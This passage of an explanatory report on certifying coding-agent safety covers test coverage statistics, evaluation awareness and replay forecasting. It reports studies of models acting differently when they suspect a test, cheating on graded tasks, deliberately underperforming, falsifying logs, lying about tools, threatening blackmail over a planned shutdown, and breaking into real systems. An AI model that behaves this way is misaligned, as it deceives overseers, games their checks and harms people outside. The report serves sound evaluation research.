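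Suppose a suite leaves out 1.5% of sessions and the agent fails in 0.1% of the others. The covered sessions add 0.985 × 0.1%, or about 0.1%, to the overall failure rate. The uncovered sessions add between 0%, if the agent never fails in them, and 1.5%, if it always does. The overall failure rate could therefore be as high as about 1.6%.

Better results inside the suite would hardly lower the worst case. Even if the agent never failed in a covered situation, the worst case would still be 1.5%, or 150 times the limit of 1 in 10,000. No suite result can certify that limit without an assumption about the sessions the suite doesn't cover. More generally, Kaur points out that a clean result on one distribution of prompts puts no upper bound on harm under another unless something links the two.

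The formula also shows that, even if the agent never fails in covered situations, the company has to assume it fails in fewer than 0.01% / 1.5% of uncovered sessions, or about 1 in 150. This is far less demanding than 1 in 10,000 and may well be true of a well-behaved agent, but the suite provides no evidence for it.

The company can reduce the uncovered share by identifying sessions where the failure is impossible. An agent can't ignore a warning in a session that has none, so those sessions count as covered, with a failure rate of zero. If only 1 in 20 of the unmatched sessions contains a warning, the uncovered share falls to 0.075%. The worst case is then 7.5 in 10,000, which is still too high.

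Alternatively, the company can replace the assumption with evidence by grading real sessions from the uncovered part. If about 450 of these sessions contain no failures, the zero-failure bound puts the failure rate there below 1 in 150 with 95% confidence. To find 450 unmatched sessions, the company has to run the matching program on about 30,000, but it has to grade only the 450. A limit of 1 in 150 for the uncovered part leaves no allowance for failures in covered situations. If the company reserves half the overall limit for those, it needs about 900 unmatched sessions without a failure.

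It could also keep adding episodes until the suite covers almost all real use. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions lack a matching episode, it would have to check about 30,000 fresh sessions and find a match for every one. Certifying the agent directly would take as many sessions. But the matching doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour, so the result remains valid after an update, as long as customers keep using the agent in the same way.

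### Weighting results by use

Under the formula, the company must weight the failure rate for each covered situation by how often that situation occurs. Suppose it runs 500 episodes and applies the results to customer A from the earlier example.

| Where the warning appears | Runs | Violations | Share of A's sessions | Contribution to A's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 100 | 0 | 3% | 0 |
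| In a file the agent opens | 100 | 0 | 1.5% | 0 |
| Deep in a long build log | 300 | 15 | 0.5% | 2.5 per 10,000 |

The unweighted failure rate is 15 in 500, or 3%. The weighted estimate is 2.5 in 10,000, or 0.025%. The weighting is the same correction as in importance sampling.

The company can also use the weights to see where it has too little evidence. A hundred runs without a failure, with the warning in the user's message, only rule out a failure rate above about 3%. Since 3% of A's sessions have the warning there, those sessions could still add up to 9 in 10,000 to the overall rate, more than three times the estimate for build logs. The company would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to lower that limit to 0.3 in 10,000. A prevalence claim needs the most runs in common situations that seem safe, although testers looking for failures naturally concentrate on build logs.

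Shi and colleagues instead chose tasks in proportion to real use. They gave each category a quota and repeatedly picked the session that filled the largest remaining shortfalls across six sets of labels. The resulting 300 sessions had a distance of only 0.006 to 0.023 from the full set. But a situation that occurs in 0.1% of sessions has a proportional share of only 0.3 sessions out of 300, so such a suite can leave out many rare situations. The method also matches each set of labels separately, so two conditions can each appear at the right frequency but never together.

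Those distances also describe the 300 sessions before screening cut them to 129. The screening excluded trivial edits and tasks that depended on private data, logins or remote systems that the team couldn't reproduce. Excluding those tasks would be a serious loss for the warning example, because an ignored warning does the most damage in sessions with access to live systems.

### Situations missing from the sample

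Suppose the company writes an episode for every type of situation in a sample of 10,000 sessions. Every sampled session then has a match, but the uncovered share of real use isn't zero, because some types of situation did not turn up. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives their combined share:

share of use in unseen types ≈ types seen exactly once / sessions sampled

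If 150 types appeared exactly once, the estimate is 150 / 10,000, or 1.5%. With a failure rate of 0.1% elsewhere, the worst case is again about 1.6%.

This works because each of the 10,000 sessions was equally likely to arrive last. The last session was of a new type only if no other session shared its type, which is true of 150 sessions. It therefore had a 1.5% chance of being new, and the next session has almost the same chance.

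*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound on the estimate's error that holds for any distribution of types. For 10,000 independent sessions and 95% confidence, the bound is about 5 percentage points, which puts the upper limit at 6.6%. The actual error is usually much smaller, but the bound is far too loose to support a claim at the level of 1 in 10,000.

The estimate also depends on how finely the company divides situations. If its only types are the three places where warnings appear, it will see each one many times and estimate that nothing is missing. But if it treats every wording as a separate type, almost every warning will be new. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that keeping paraphrases separate raises the number of types seen once, so it treats its estimates as upper bounds.

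Repeated requests, by contrast, lower the estimate of how common new situations are. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) filtered out frequently repeated text from a later version of WildChat, which cut it from 1,016,665 conversations to 247,830. Removing repeats from the company's log would make new situations look more common than they are in its traffic. Keeping them is correct for today's traffic, but if they come from a few customers' automated jobs, the estimate will be too low once those customers leave.

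A discovery curve plots the number of types found against the number of sessions sampled. It rises steeply while common types turn up, then flattens. Its slope is the chance that the next session is of a new type. At 10,000 sessions that chance is about 1.5%, so the company would expect about 1.5 new types per 100 further sessions.

The number of types seen twice helps to extend the curve. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the minimum number of unseen types as the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. If 50 types appeared exactly twice, this gives 150² / (2 × 50) = 225 unseen types. Together they make up 1.5% of use, so each occurs on average in 1 session in 15,000. If all were equally rare, the unseen share would fall to 0.77% after another 10,000 sessions and to 0.01% after about 75,000 more. Some types are probably much rarer than others,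 so the decline would take longer.

Ecologists developed many of these methods to estimate how many species a survey had missed. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied them to fuzzing, in which a program tests software by generating huge numbers of inputs. Each input is like a captured insect, and its species might be the path it takes through the software being tested. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates had fairly low bias and improved with more inputs, even though the fuzzer built new inputs from earlier successful ones, which violates the assumption of independent sampling.

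If no input has yet exposed an error, the first one that does will be a new species. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input is a new species is therefore an upper limit on the chance that it exposes an error, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains. In fuzzing, this limit applies to the fuzzer's inputs and may not hold for users' inputs. A random sample of sessions avoids that problem, but the agent may not behave the same way each time it meets a situation. If the sample contains only one build-log warning, an agent that ignores such warnings one time in 20 will probably heed it, and the company will have seen the situation without seeing the failure.

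*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate by setting a minimum number of examples for each situation. The company could require 59, the number of runs that gives a 95% chance of exposing this fault. Many situations seen only a few times would then count as uncovered, and the uncovered share would be well above 1.5%.

Reviewers can also count types of misbehaviour instead of types of situation. If two kinds of misbehaviour each appear exactly once in 10,000 sessions, the estimated chance that the next session brings a new kind is 2 in 10,000. The ordinary estimate is valid only if the company fixed the sample size in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a version that remains valid if testers check the results as they go and stop once the risk looks low enough.

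### Do similar situations bring similar behaviour?

Matching a session to an episode is useful only if the agent behaves similarly in both. To test how much one extra sentence matters, Stamatis and colleagues sent several models requests about self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse, then sent the same requests with "This is for a presentation" added. The table gives the share of harmful responses for some cases.

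| Model and topic | Original request | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, substance abuse | 4.1% | 43.0% |
| Kimi K2, eating disorders | 38.1% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.1, eating disorders | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2, eating disorders | 54.0% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.2, self-harm | 29.0% | 23.0% |
| Ash, self-harm | 0.4% | 10.0% |

Most matching methods would treat the two versions of a request as the same situation. Yet the sentence raised one model's rate tenfold and slightly lowered another's, so the company can't apply a standard correction. In Angell and colleagues' tests, rewording a request sometimes had an even larger effect.

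Other behaviour is less sensitive to how closely a test matches real use. Slinko and colleagues split 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks into three messages each, as a user who reveals requirements gradually might. This roughly doubled the agents' costs but did not consistently change how many tasks they solved. The researchers ran each condition only three times and did no significance tests, so a small effect is possible. Even so, a test may resemble real use closely enough to predict whether an agent can finish a job, but not whether it will heed a warning.

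Errors of this kind affect the covered part of the formula. Suppose the agent fails in 0.1% of runs of the episodes but in 1% of the real sessions that match them. The covered part then adds almost 1 percentage point to the overall failure rate, two thirds as much as the worst case for the uncovered part. The company can get some idea of the risk by writing several variants of each episode, with the warning reworded or moved within the same file. If the failure rate varies tenfold among variants that the matching program treats as equivalent, the threshold is too loose, and the true uncovered share is larger than the reported one.

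## Does a system behave in a test as it does in use?

An agent may ignore a warning in a test and act on the same warning when working for a real user, or the reverse. There are three main reasons. The test may differ from real use in some way that matters, the developers may have trained the agent on the test or on similar ones, or the agent may recognise that it is being tested. A company can deal with the first two by writing better or newer episodes, but an agent that recognises the old episodes as tests may recognise the new ones too.

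### Tests that differ from real use

A model can mistake a test for real use and still behave differently once it is deployed. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a model that designs a company's security infrastructure in a test and believes the job is real. If the company later uses the model in a different security role, the test may be a poor guide to its behaviour there.

OpenAI had a related problem with a model trained for long-running tasks, which give a model more opportunities to do something it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that internal use revealed new kinds of failure that the pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

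Test tasks can also be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Failures on those tasks are weak evidence of how an agent handles real jobs.

### Training on the test

A test's answers may have been in a model's training data, or the model may find them during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) examines a test in which models search the web for obscure information. The test's answers have leaked into papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, where a model can find them while searching. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test and decrypted the answers.

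Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how Anthropic checked for memorised answers in a study of software bugs. The researchers asked nine models about 21 publicly disclosed bugs without showing them the code, and about invented bugs to see how often a model claimed to remember something that did not exist. Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed after that.

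The models also searched the source code for the bugs. The table shows how many two of them found.

| Model | Of the 12 bugs that at least one model recalled | Of the 9 bugs that no model recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 10 | 5 |

Mythos 5.2 found 83% of the bugs in the first group and 56% of those in the second, so memory may have helped it. But Opus 4.5 recalled none of the 21 bugs and also did better on the first group, which suggests that the bugs in that group are easier to find.

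Although a test of warnings has no secret answer to leak, a company may keep adjusting its agent until it passes the suite, and the agent may learn to heed warnings only in episodes like those. The company can check for this by writing new episodes and comparing the agent's results on the two sets. Suppose release 5.0 acts against the warning in 5% of 300 old episodes and 15% of 300 new ones. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. If a release from before the company began using the old episodes does equally well on both sets, the new ones are probably no harder, and release 5.0 has probably learned the test.

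Training on graded tasks can also make a system behave worse in tests than in use. Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them malformed or impossible. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, this model often cheated on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary version on tasks unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

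Tests would therefore exaggerate how dangerous this model is in ordinary conversation. That is less reassuring for a coding agent, which might treat the automated tests found in most real software projects as graders.

### How often models recognise tests

Needham and colleagues introduced the term evaluation awareness in 2025 and showed that leading models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use. The models also overestimated how often they were in a test, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*.

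Developers usually measure how often a model says, in its written reasoning or its answer, that it may be in a test. Williams and colleagues found such statements, called voiced awareness, in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but in 0.018% of production traffic. The rate in replayed conversations was much closer to the production rate.

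Some of this awareness emerges from training unrelated to safety. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined OpenAI's o3 during training that was meant to improve its abilities and included no alignment tasks. The share of alignment-test samples in which the model voiced awareness of being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%.

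Schoen and Nitishinskaya also studied a broader behaviour they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone might grade or monitor it, whether or not it is in a test. Metagaming increased in tests of ability too, and longer reasoning did not explain the increase.

Voiced awareness is an incomplete measure because a model can act on a suspicion without mentioning it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* cites a case in which Anthropic's Mythos behaved as if in a test but left no trace of this in its reasoning. Anthropic therefore also examines its models' internal activity. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports the model's safety tests, a judge scored how strongly internal signs of awareness were connected to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit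 transcripts reached the threshold for such a connection, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema objects that the system card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour. Without those, a reader knows that awareness influenced many of the test results but cannot tell whether the model looked safer or less safe as a result.

Suppose the agent behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. The company runs 30,000 episodes that reflect real use and sees no violations, but the agent recognised 80% of them. Only the other 6,000 are evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and they support an upper limit on the violation rate of 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Even this assumes that the company can tell which 6,000 they are. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment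 assessment of a leading model because the model had said it was being tested, which made the tests unreliable.

### Warnings in tests and in real coding sessions

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, measured this difference for nearly the same behaviour as in the warning example. Their test gives an agent a long task in which it comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. They compared the results with decisions in anonymised real sessions from OpenAI's Codex.

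All six models had lower success rates in the test than in the real sessions, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's report on the study. The models voiced awareness in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

The real rates are far higher than the 0.018% that Williams and colleagues found in production traffic. The studies covered different products and models, but the choice of cases probably contributes to the gap too. Most ordinary conversations contain nothing that looks like a test, while Hsu and Arnesen chose sessions in which the agent faced a warning or similar obstacle.

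The researchers matched the two settings by looking for production decisions that depended on a distinction similar to the one in the test. They acknowledge that the match is approximate. Testers often make the forbidden step the quickest way to finish the job, while a real user's warning may come with an easy alternative. The agent would then do better in real sessions even if it never suspected a test. The models may also have had different users, so one model's real cases could be easier than another's.

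The agents performed better in production than in the test, but they were still not reliable there. Their overall success rate in the test was 46.1%, and the gap was at most 37.4 points. If each model counts equally, the average success rate in the real cases was therefore no higher than about 84%, so the agents failed in at least about a sixth of them. This is a share of the cases that contained such a decision, and most sessions contain none.

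#### Awareness or a wrong guess?

If awareness alone explained the gap, its size would follow a simple formula:

gap = (awareness in the test − awareness in use) × (success when unaware − success when aware)

A hypothetical model shows test awareness in 70% of test cases and 10% of real ones, and its success rate is 24 points lower in tests than in use. To explain the whole gap, awareness would have to lower its success rate by 24 / 0.6 = 40 points. Telling the model in every test case that it was being tested would then make it aware in the remaining 30% as well, and its success rate in tests should fall by another 0.3 × 40 = 12 points.

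Hsu and Arnesen found that simply telling the agents they were being evaluated made no significant difference to their success, but telling them what the test was for did. Success rose substantially when the stated purpose was correct and fell substantially when it was incorrect. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with Codex, because the tasks stayed the same and only the instructions changed.

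The agents' own guesses about the test's purpose showed the same pattern. Agents succeeded 61.3% of the time when they worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a file or a tool's output, hoping the agent will follow them. An agent that mistakes a genuine warning for such an attack will think that ignoring it is correct. Some of the 38.5-point difference could have another cause, since agents may guess wrongly more often in harder episodes.

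Research on a different model supports this explanation. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined Qwen3-32B's reasoning about requests in a safety test. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its boundaries.

#### Comparing models despite the gap

As noted earlier, OpenAI found that models with better scores on its warnings test also tended to do better in production. This is possible despite the large gaps, because a test that underestimates every model by a similar amount leaves their order unchanged.

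However, the gaps were not equal. A model with 50% success in the test and a gap of 10 points succeeds 60% of the time in use, while one with 45% in the test and a gap of 37 points succeeds 82%. With only six models, the correlation between the two rankings would also have to be at least about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The test is therefore more useful for telling a good model from a bad one than for choosing between two similar releases.

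A new release could improve its score just by guessing the test's purpose correctly more often. Suppose release 4.2 guesses correctly in 30% of attempts, guesses the opposite in 40% and has no clear guess in the other 30%. If these attempts succeed 61.3%, 22.8% and 46% of the time, respectively, the overall success rate is about 41%. If release 4.3 guesses correctly in 60% of attempts and guesses the opposite in 10%, and the success rate for each kind of guess stays the same, the overall rate rises to about 53%, although the release treats warnings no better in real use.

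### Evidence in the other direction

Earlier results had led many researchers to expect models to behave better in tests. In a 2025 study, Schoen and colleagues found that o3's awareness of being in an alignment test affected how often it misbehaved. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said in a talk summarised in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced it.

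Anthropic found something similar in 2026 by changing a model's internal activity. According to the Russian news outlet The Insider (2026), the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play an email assistant that learns that a manager who plans to shut it down is hiding an affair. The model never blackmailed the manager, but the concepts "fake" and "fictional" were active inside it before it began to reply. When the researchers suppressed these concepts, it sometimes threatened to expose the affair. The suppression may also have affected other parts of its reasoning, so the result can't show how often the model would blackmail someone in real use.

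Other researchers told the model it was in a test. *WARP* did this with agents that browse the web and face prompt injections. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The next table compares their results with those from OpenAI's warnings test and from the version of Claude trained to cheat.

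| Model or test | What the researchers added | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Six OpenAI models, warnings test | A statement that it was an evaluation | No significant change |
| Browser agents, DoomArena benchmark | An explicit sign that it was an evaluation | Attacks succeeded 10.9 percentage points less often |
| Claude Fable 5.1, one task with a tempting shortcut | The line about a benchmark | Cheating fell from 57% to 53% |
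| Claude Fable 5.2, same task | The same line | Cheating fell from 34% to 7% |
| Claude trained on bad tasks | A statement about grading and a visible grader | It did harmful things that it otherwise refused to do |

A neutral sign of the same length had no such effect on the browser agents, so the extra text alone does not explain their result. peralice calls the Fable result very tentative. It comes from a single task, chosen because it had been the most revealing in earlier work. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a different task, which had exploitable flaws but was not a deliberate trap. If the pattern holds, this model's low cheating rate on obvious traps is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, and one update was enough to cause the problem.

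Metagaming and misbehaviour can also fall in one test and rise in another between two versions of the same model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared o3 near the end of its ability training with the version that OpenAI released. In a test of whether it would falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test of whether it would deliberately underperform, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. The improvement in the first test may be genuine, or the model may have stopped writing out reasoning that still guides its behaviour. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell these explanations apart.

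Models may behave worse in tests because they think researchers want to see misbehaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that this belief, rather than a plan to deceive or survive, may explain some of the behaviour that researchers treated as scheming in earlier tests.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

Models can also mistake real situations for tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

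The models had been given a false description of their situation, but Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned. They had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal security test. It's less clear that a mistaken belief caused this. Kumari points out in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that OpenAI says its models became highly focused on solving the test, but does not explicitly conclude that they recognised it as a test.

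Models also rate a test as possible when nobody has suggested one. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, models that had been told they were serving real users estimated a 15% to 55% probability that they were being tested. Text in the style of an AI researcher raised the estimate further. An AI company's coding agent may therefore behave differently when employees try it out than when customers use it.

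Such suspicions matter for a certificate because they can account for much of the real failure rate. Suppose the coding agent suspects a test in 10% of the real sessions that contain a warning. It ignores the warning in 5% of these sessions, because it thinks nothing real is at stake, and in 0.1% of the other sessions with a warning. The failure rate across all sessions with a warning is 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 0.1% = 0.59%, and the sessions in which the agent suspects a test account for about 85% of the failures. Episodes that the agent recognises as tests are then useful evidence about how it behaves in those sessions, so the company shouldn't simply discard them.

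In its guidance for Claude, Anthropic asks it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and to act as if the consequences may be real. If a model reliably did this, its awareness of being tested would matter much less, both for test results and for real use.

### More realistic episodes

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* describes three ways to reduce the problem: making tests more like deployment, limiting what training teaches models about tests, and suppressing awareness directly. Anthropic is pursuing the first. According to Kumari, its recent tests include scenarios based on real internal transcripts and supported by realistic infrastructure. Anthropic also wants evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring after release.

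*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that open models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was, so more detail doesn't necessarily make a test more convincing. Removing instructions that encouraged the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated this awareness even in capable models. For the warning example, the plausibility finding suggests asking whether a developer would ever give the agent such a job before adding realistic file names and commit histories.

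The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that the model voiced awareness of being tested at similar rates in safety tests and in deployment traffic, except in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. The developers had expected this exception because the model sometimes points out that a user is attempting a jailbreak. Similar rates don't guarantee similar behaviour, since models can recognise tests without saying so and tests can differ from real use in other ways.

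Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, give a reason for caution about voiced awareness. They rewrote prompts so that models did worse than chance at telling tests from real use. But given a random test prompt and a random real one, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could still tell which was which more than 98% of the time. The classifier may have relied on differences that don't affect behaviour, but the rewritten prompts still contained information that a model could use.

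Across 37 open models, Nayan and colleagues also found that the ability to detect tests, the effect of detection on behaviour and the ease of controlling that effect varied independently. A low awareness score is therefore not enough to show that a model will behave in use as it did in the test.

Test scenarios also have to become more realistic as models improve. OpenAI notes that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that look planted, so a newer model may detect a test that an earlier one treated as real. This makes it harder to compare releases over several years using a fixed suite. A drop in violations could mean that the agent has improved, or that it now identifies the old episodes as tests.

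### Measuring the gap for a particular agent

The coding company can't use another study's results to correct its own. It would assume that real violation rates are higher than those in its tests if it relied on the 2025 results for o3, but lower if it relied on the results from Codex.

The company can estimate the direction of the gap for its own agent by comparing test cases with closely matched real ones. With 300 of each, and success rates of around 50% and 75%, the margin of error for the gap is about 7.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect most gaps of the size that Hsu and Arnesen found, but far too imprecise to correct a failure rate near 1 in 10,000. If 1 session in 20 contains a warning, the company has to search about 6,000 sessions to find 300 that do, and more if only some are a good match.

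The company can also run each episode in several versions, some stating the test's true purpose and some stating a false one. If the violation rate changes sharply between versions, the result depends on what the agent infers about the testers' aims. The company can run this check before release because it needs no real sessions. But an agent that passes may still behave differently in use, for example because sessions are longer or warnings are less obvious.

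An outside certifier can run the second check, but usually not the first, because developers keep users' conversations private. In November 2026, Transluce announced a six-week pilot in which its staff will work inside OpenAI and assess how well the company's alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises independent findings for both the company and the public. Even if an outsider has verified a gap, the result applies only to the model and tests compared. The difference between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 is a good reason to measure the gap again after each update.

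## Can recorded conversations be replayed to forecast behaviour before release?

A company can test its next release by replaying recorded conversations from the current one. The situations come from users, as in a live sample, but users never see the new responses. Almost all the evidence on how well this works comes from OpenAI's research on replay, which it calls deployment simulation.

### The procedure

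Williams and colleagues divide the method into five steps.

1. Sample openings. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, keep everything up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Regenerate the next reply. The new model answers in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search for new misbehaviour. An automated audit looks through the replies for problems that nobody is tracking yet.
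4. Freeze the graders and forecast. The team adds any new problems to its list and fixes the grading instructions. The rate of each behaviour in the replayed replies is the forecast.
5. Check the forecast. After release, the same graders judge real conversations with the new model.

The same graders are used before and after release, so the check shows how well replay predicts their verdicts. If a grader misses half of all violations, a forecast can match the measured rate and still be half the true rate.

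The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The team tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven involved forbidden or harmful content, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a tool. GPT-5 Thinking graded the final reply of each conversation.

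All the rates are therefore per reply, but the coding agent's certificate is per session. If a session has ten replies and violations occur independently, a limit of 1 in 10,000 sessions means about 1 in 100,000 replies. The company would need about 300,000 replies without a violation to support that limit.

### Will a behaviour become more or less common?

Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts, which are real prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. The prompts cover nine kinds of forbidden content, and the comparison covered three changes of model, giving 27 cases. The table shows how often each method predicted the direction of the change in real use.

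| Change in the real rate | Cases | Replay correct | Difficult prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

Replay did much better on the large changes, which matter most for a decision to release. On the small ones, neither method did much better than a coin toss.

Three of the six large changes that the difficult prompts missed concern extremist content. Every model had a perfect score on those prompts, so they predicted no change. The team reasonably counted this as an error, since a test that every model passes gives no warning. But without those three cases, replay gets 9 of 10 large changes right and the difficult prompts get 7. Replay's three successes on extremism also depend on very few conversations. GPT-5.1's rate was 2 in 100,000, or about four conversations in the sample.

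Replay could also forecast the behaviours that the difficult prompts don't cover. Across all 20 behaviours, it predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

### How common will it be?

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so the forecast for a behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies might be 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

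That correlation is weaker evidence for replay than it looks, because misbehaviour that is common or rare in one model tends to stay so in the next. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and about 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Both methods have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

The individual forecasts were very uneven. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

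| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay accurately predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often. But it was badly wrong about calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate was 21 times too low. It implied a sharp fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the actual rate tripled.

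In the formal comparison, replay did not beat the assumption that rates stay the same (p = 0.66). The test scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the counts the team later observed. Replay scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average, and that would be true even if calculator hacking were excluded.

Williams and colleagues report that replay came closer to the real rate than assuming no change did for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This division favours replay, because assuming no change is always wrong by at least 1.5 times in the first group. A company also can't know before release which group a behaviour will fall into.

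To use replay for a certificate, the coding company would have to allow for such errors. If it assumes that the true rate could be three times the forecast, it needs a replayed rate below 1 in 30,000 sessions to claim 1 in 10,000. That takes about 90,000 clean replays of whole sessions. Even a threefold margin would have been too small for 3 of the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts.

### The preregistration and its corrections

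The GPT-5.4 forecasts deserve more weight than those for earlier models, which the team produced after the fact. The team preregistered the GPT-5.4 forecasts by filing them and the planned statistical tests with a public registry before looking at the results, so it couldn't adjust either to fit.

The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After looking, it found a mistake in the code that turned difficult-prompt scores into forecast rates, and a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

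| Version | Replay against no change | Replay against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, before seeing outcomes | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The p-values come from a sign-flip test. If neither method were better, each behaviour's difference in score would be equally likely to favour either one. Nine behaviours give 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of signs. In the final version, 24 of these favour replay at least as strongly as the observed pattern, so the p-value is 24/512, or about 0.047.

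This is just below the usual 0.05 limit, but Williams and colleagues say the result should not count as confirmatory. The method of a confirmatory test has to be settled before anyone sees the outcomes, and this one includes corrections made afterwards. Both corrections made replay look worse, so there is little reason to suspect that the team made them to get a good result. Still, the only forecasts the team filed before release did not significantly beat either alternative.

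The difficult prompts were also a weak baseline in this test. To convert scores on those prompts into rates, the team fitted a line for each behaviour through just three points, one for each earlier model. For help with non-violent crime, the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

### Finding new kinds of misbehaviour

A forecast covers only the behaviours on its list, and a new model may do something that isn't on it. Calculator hacking, for example, was new in GPT-5.1. The team later ran its audit on a replay of that release and found the behaviour, so replay would have revealed it before release.

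For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. It checked this by auditing about 700,000 real replies after release.

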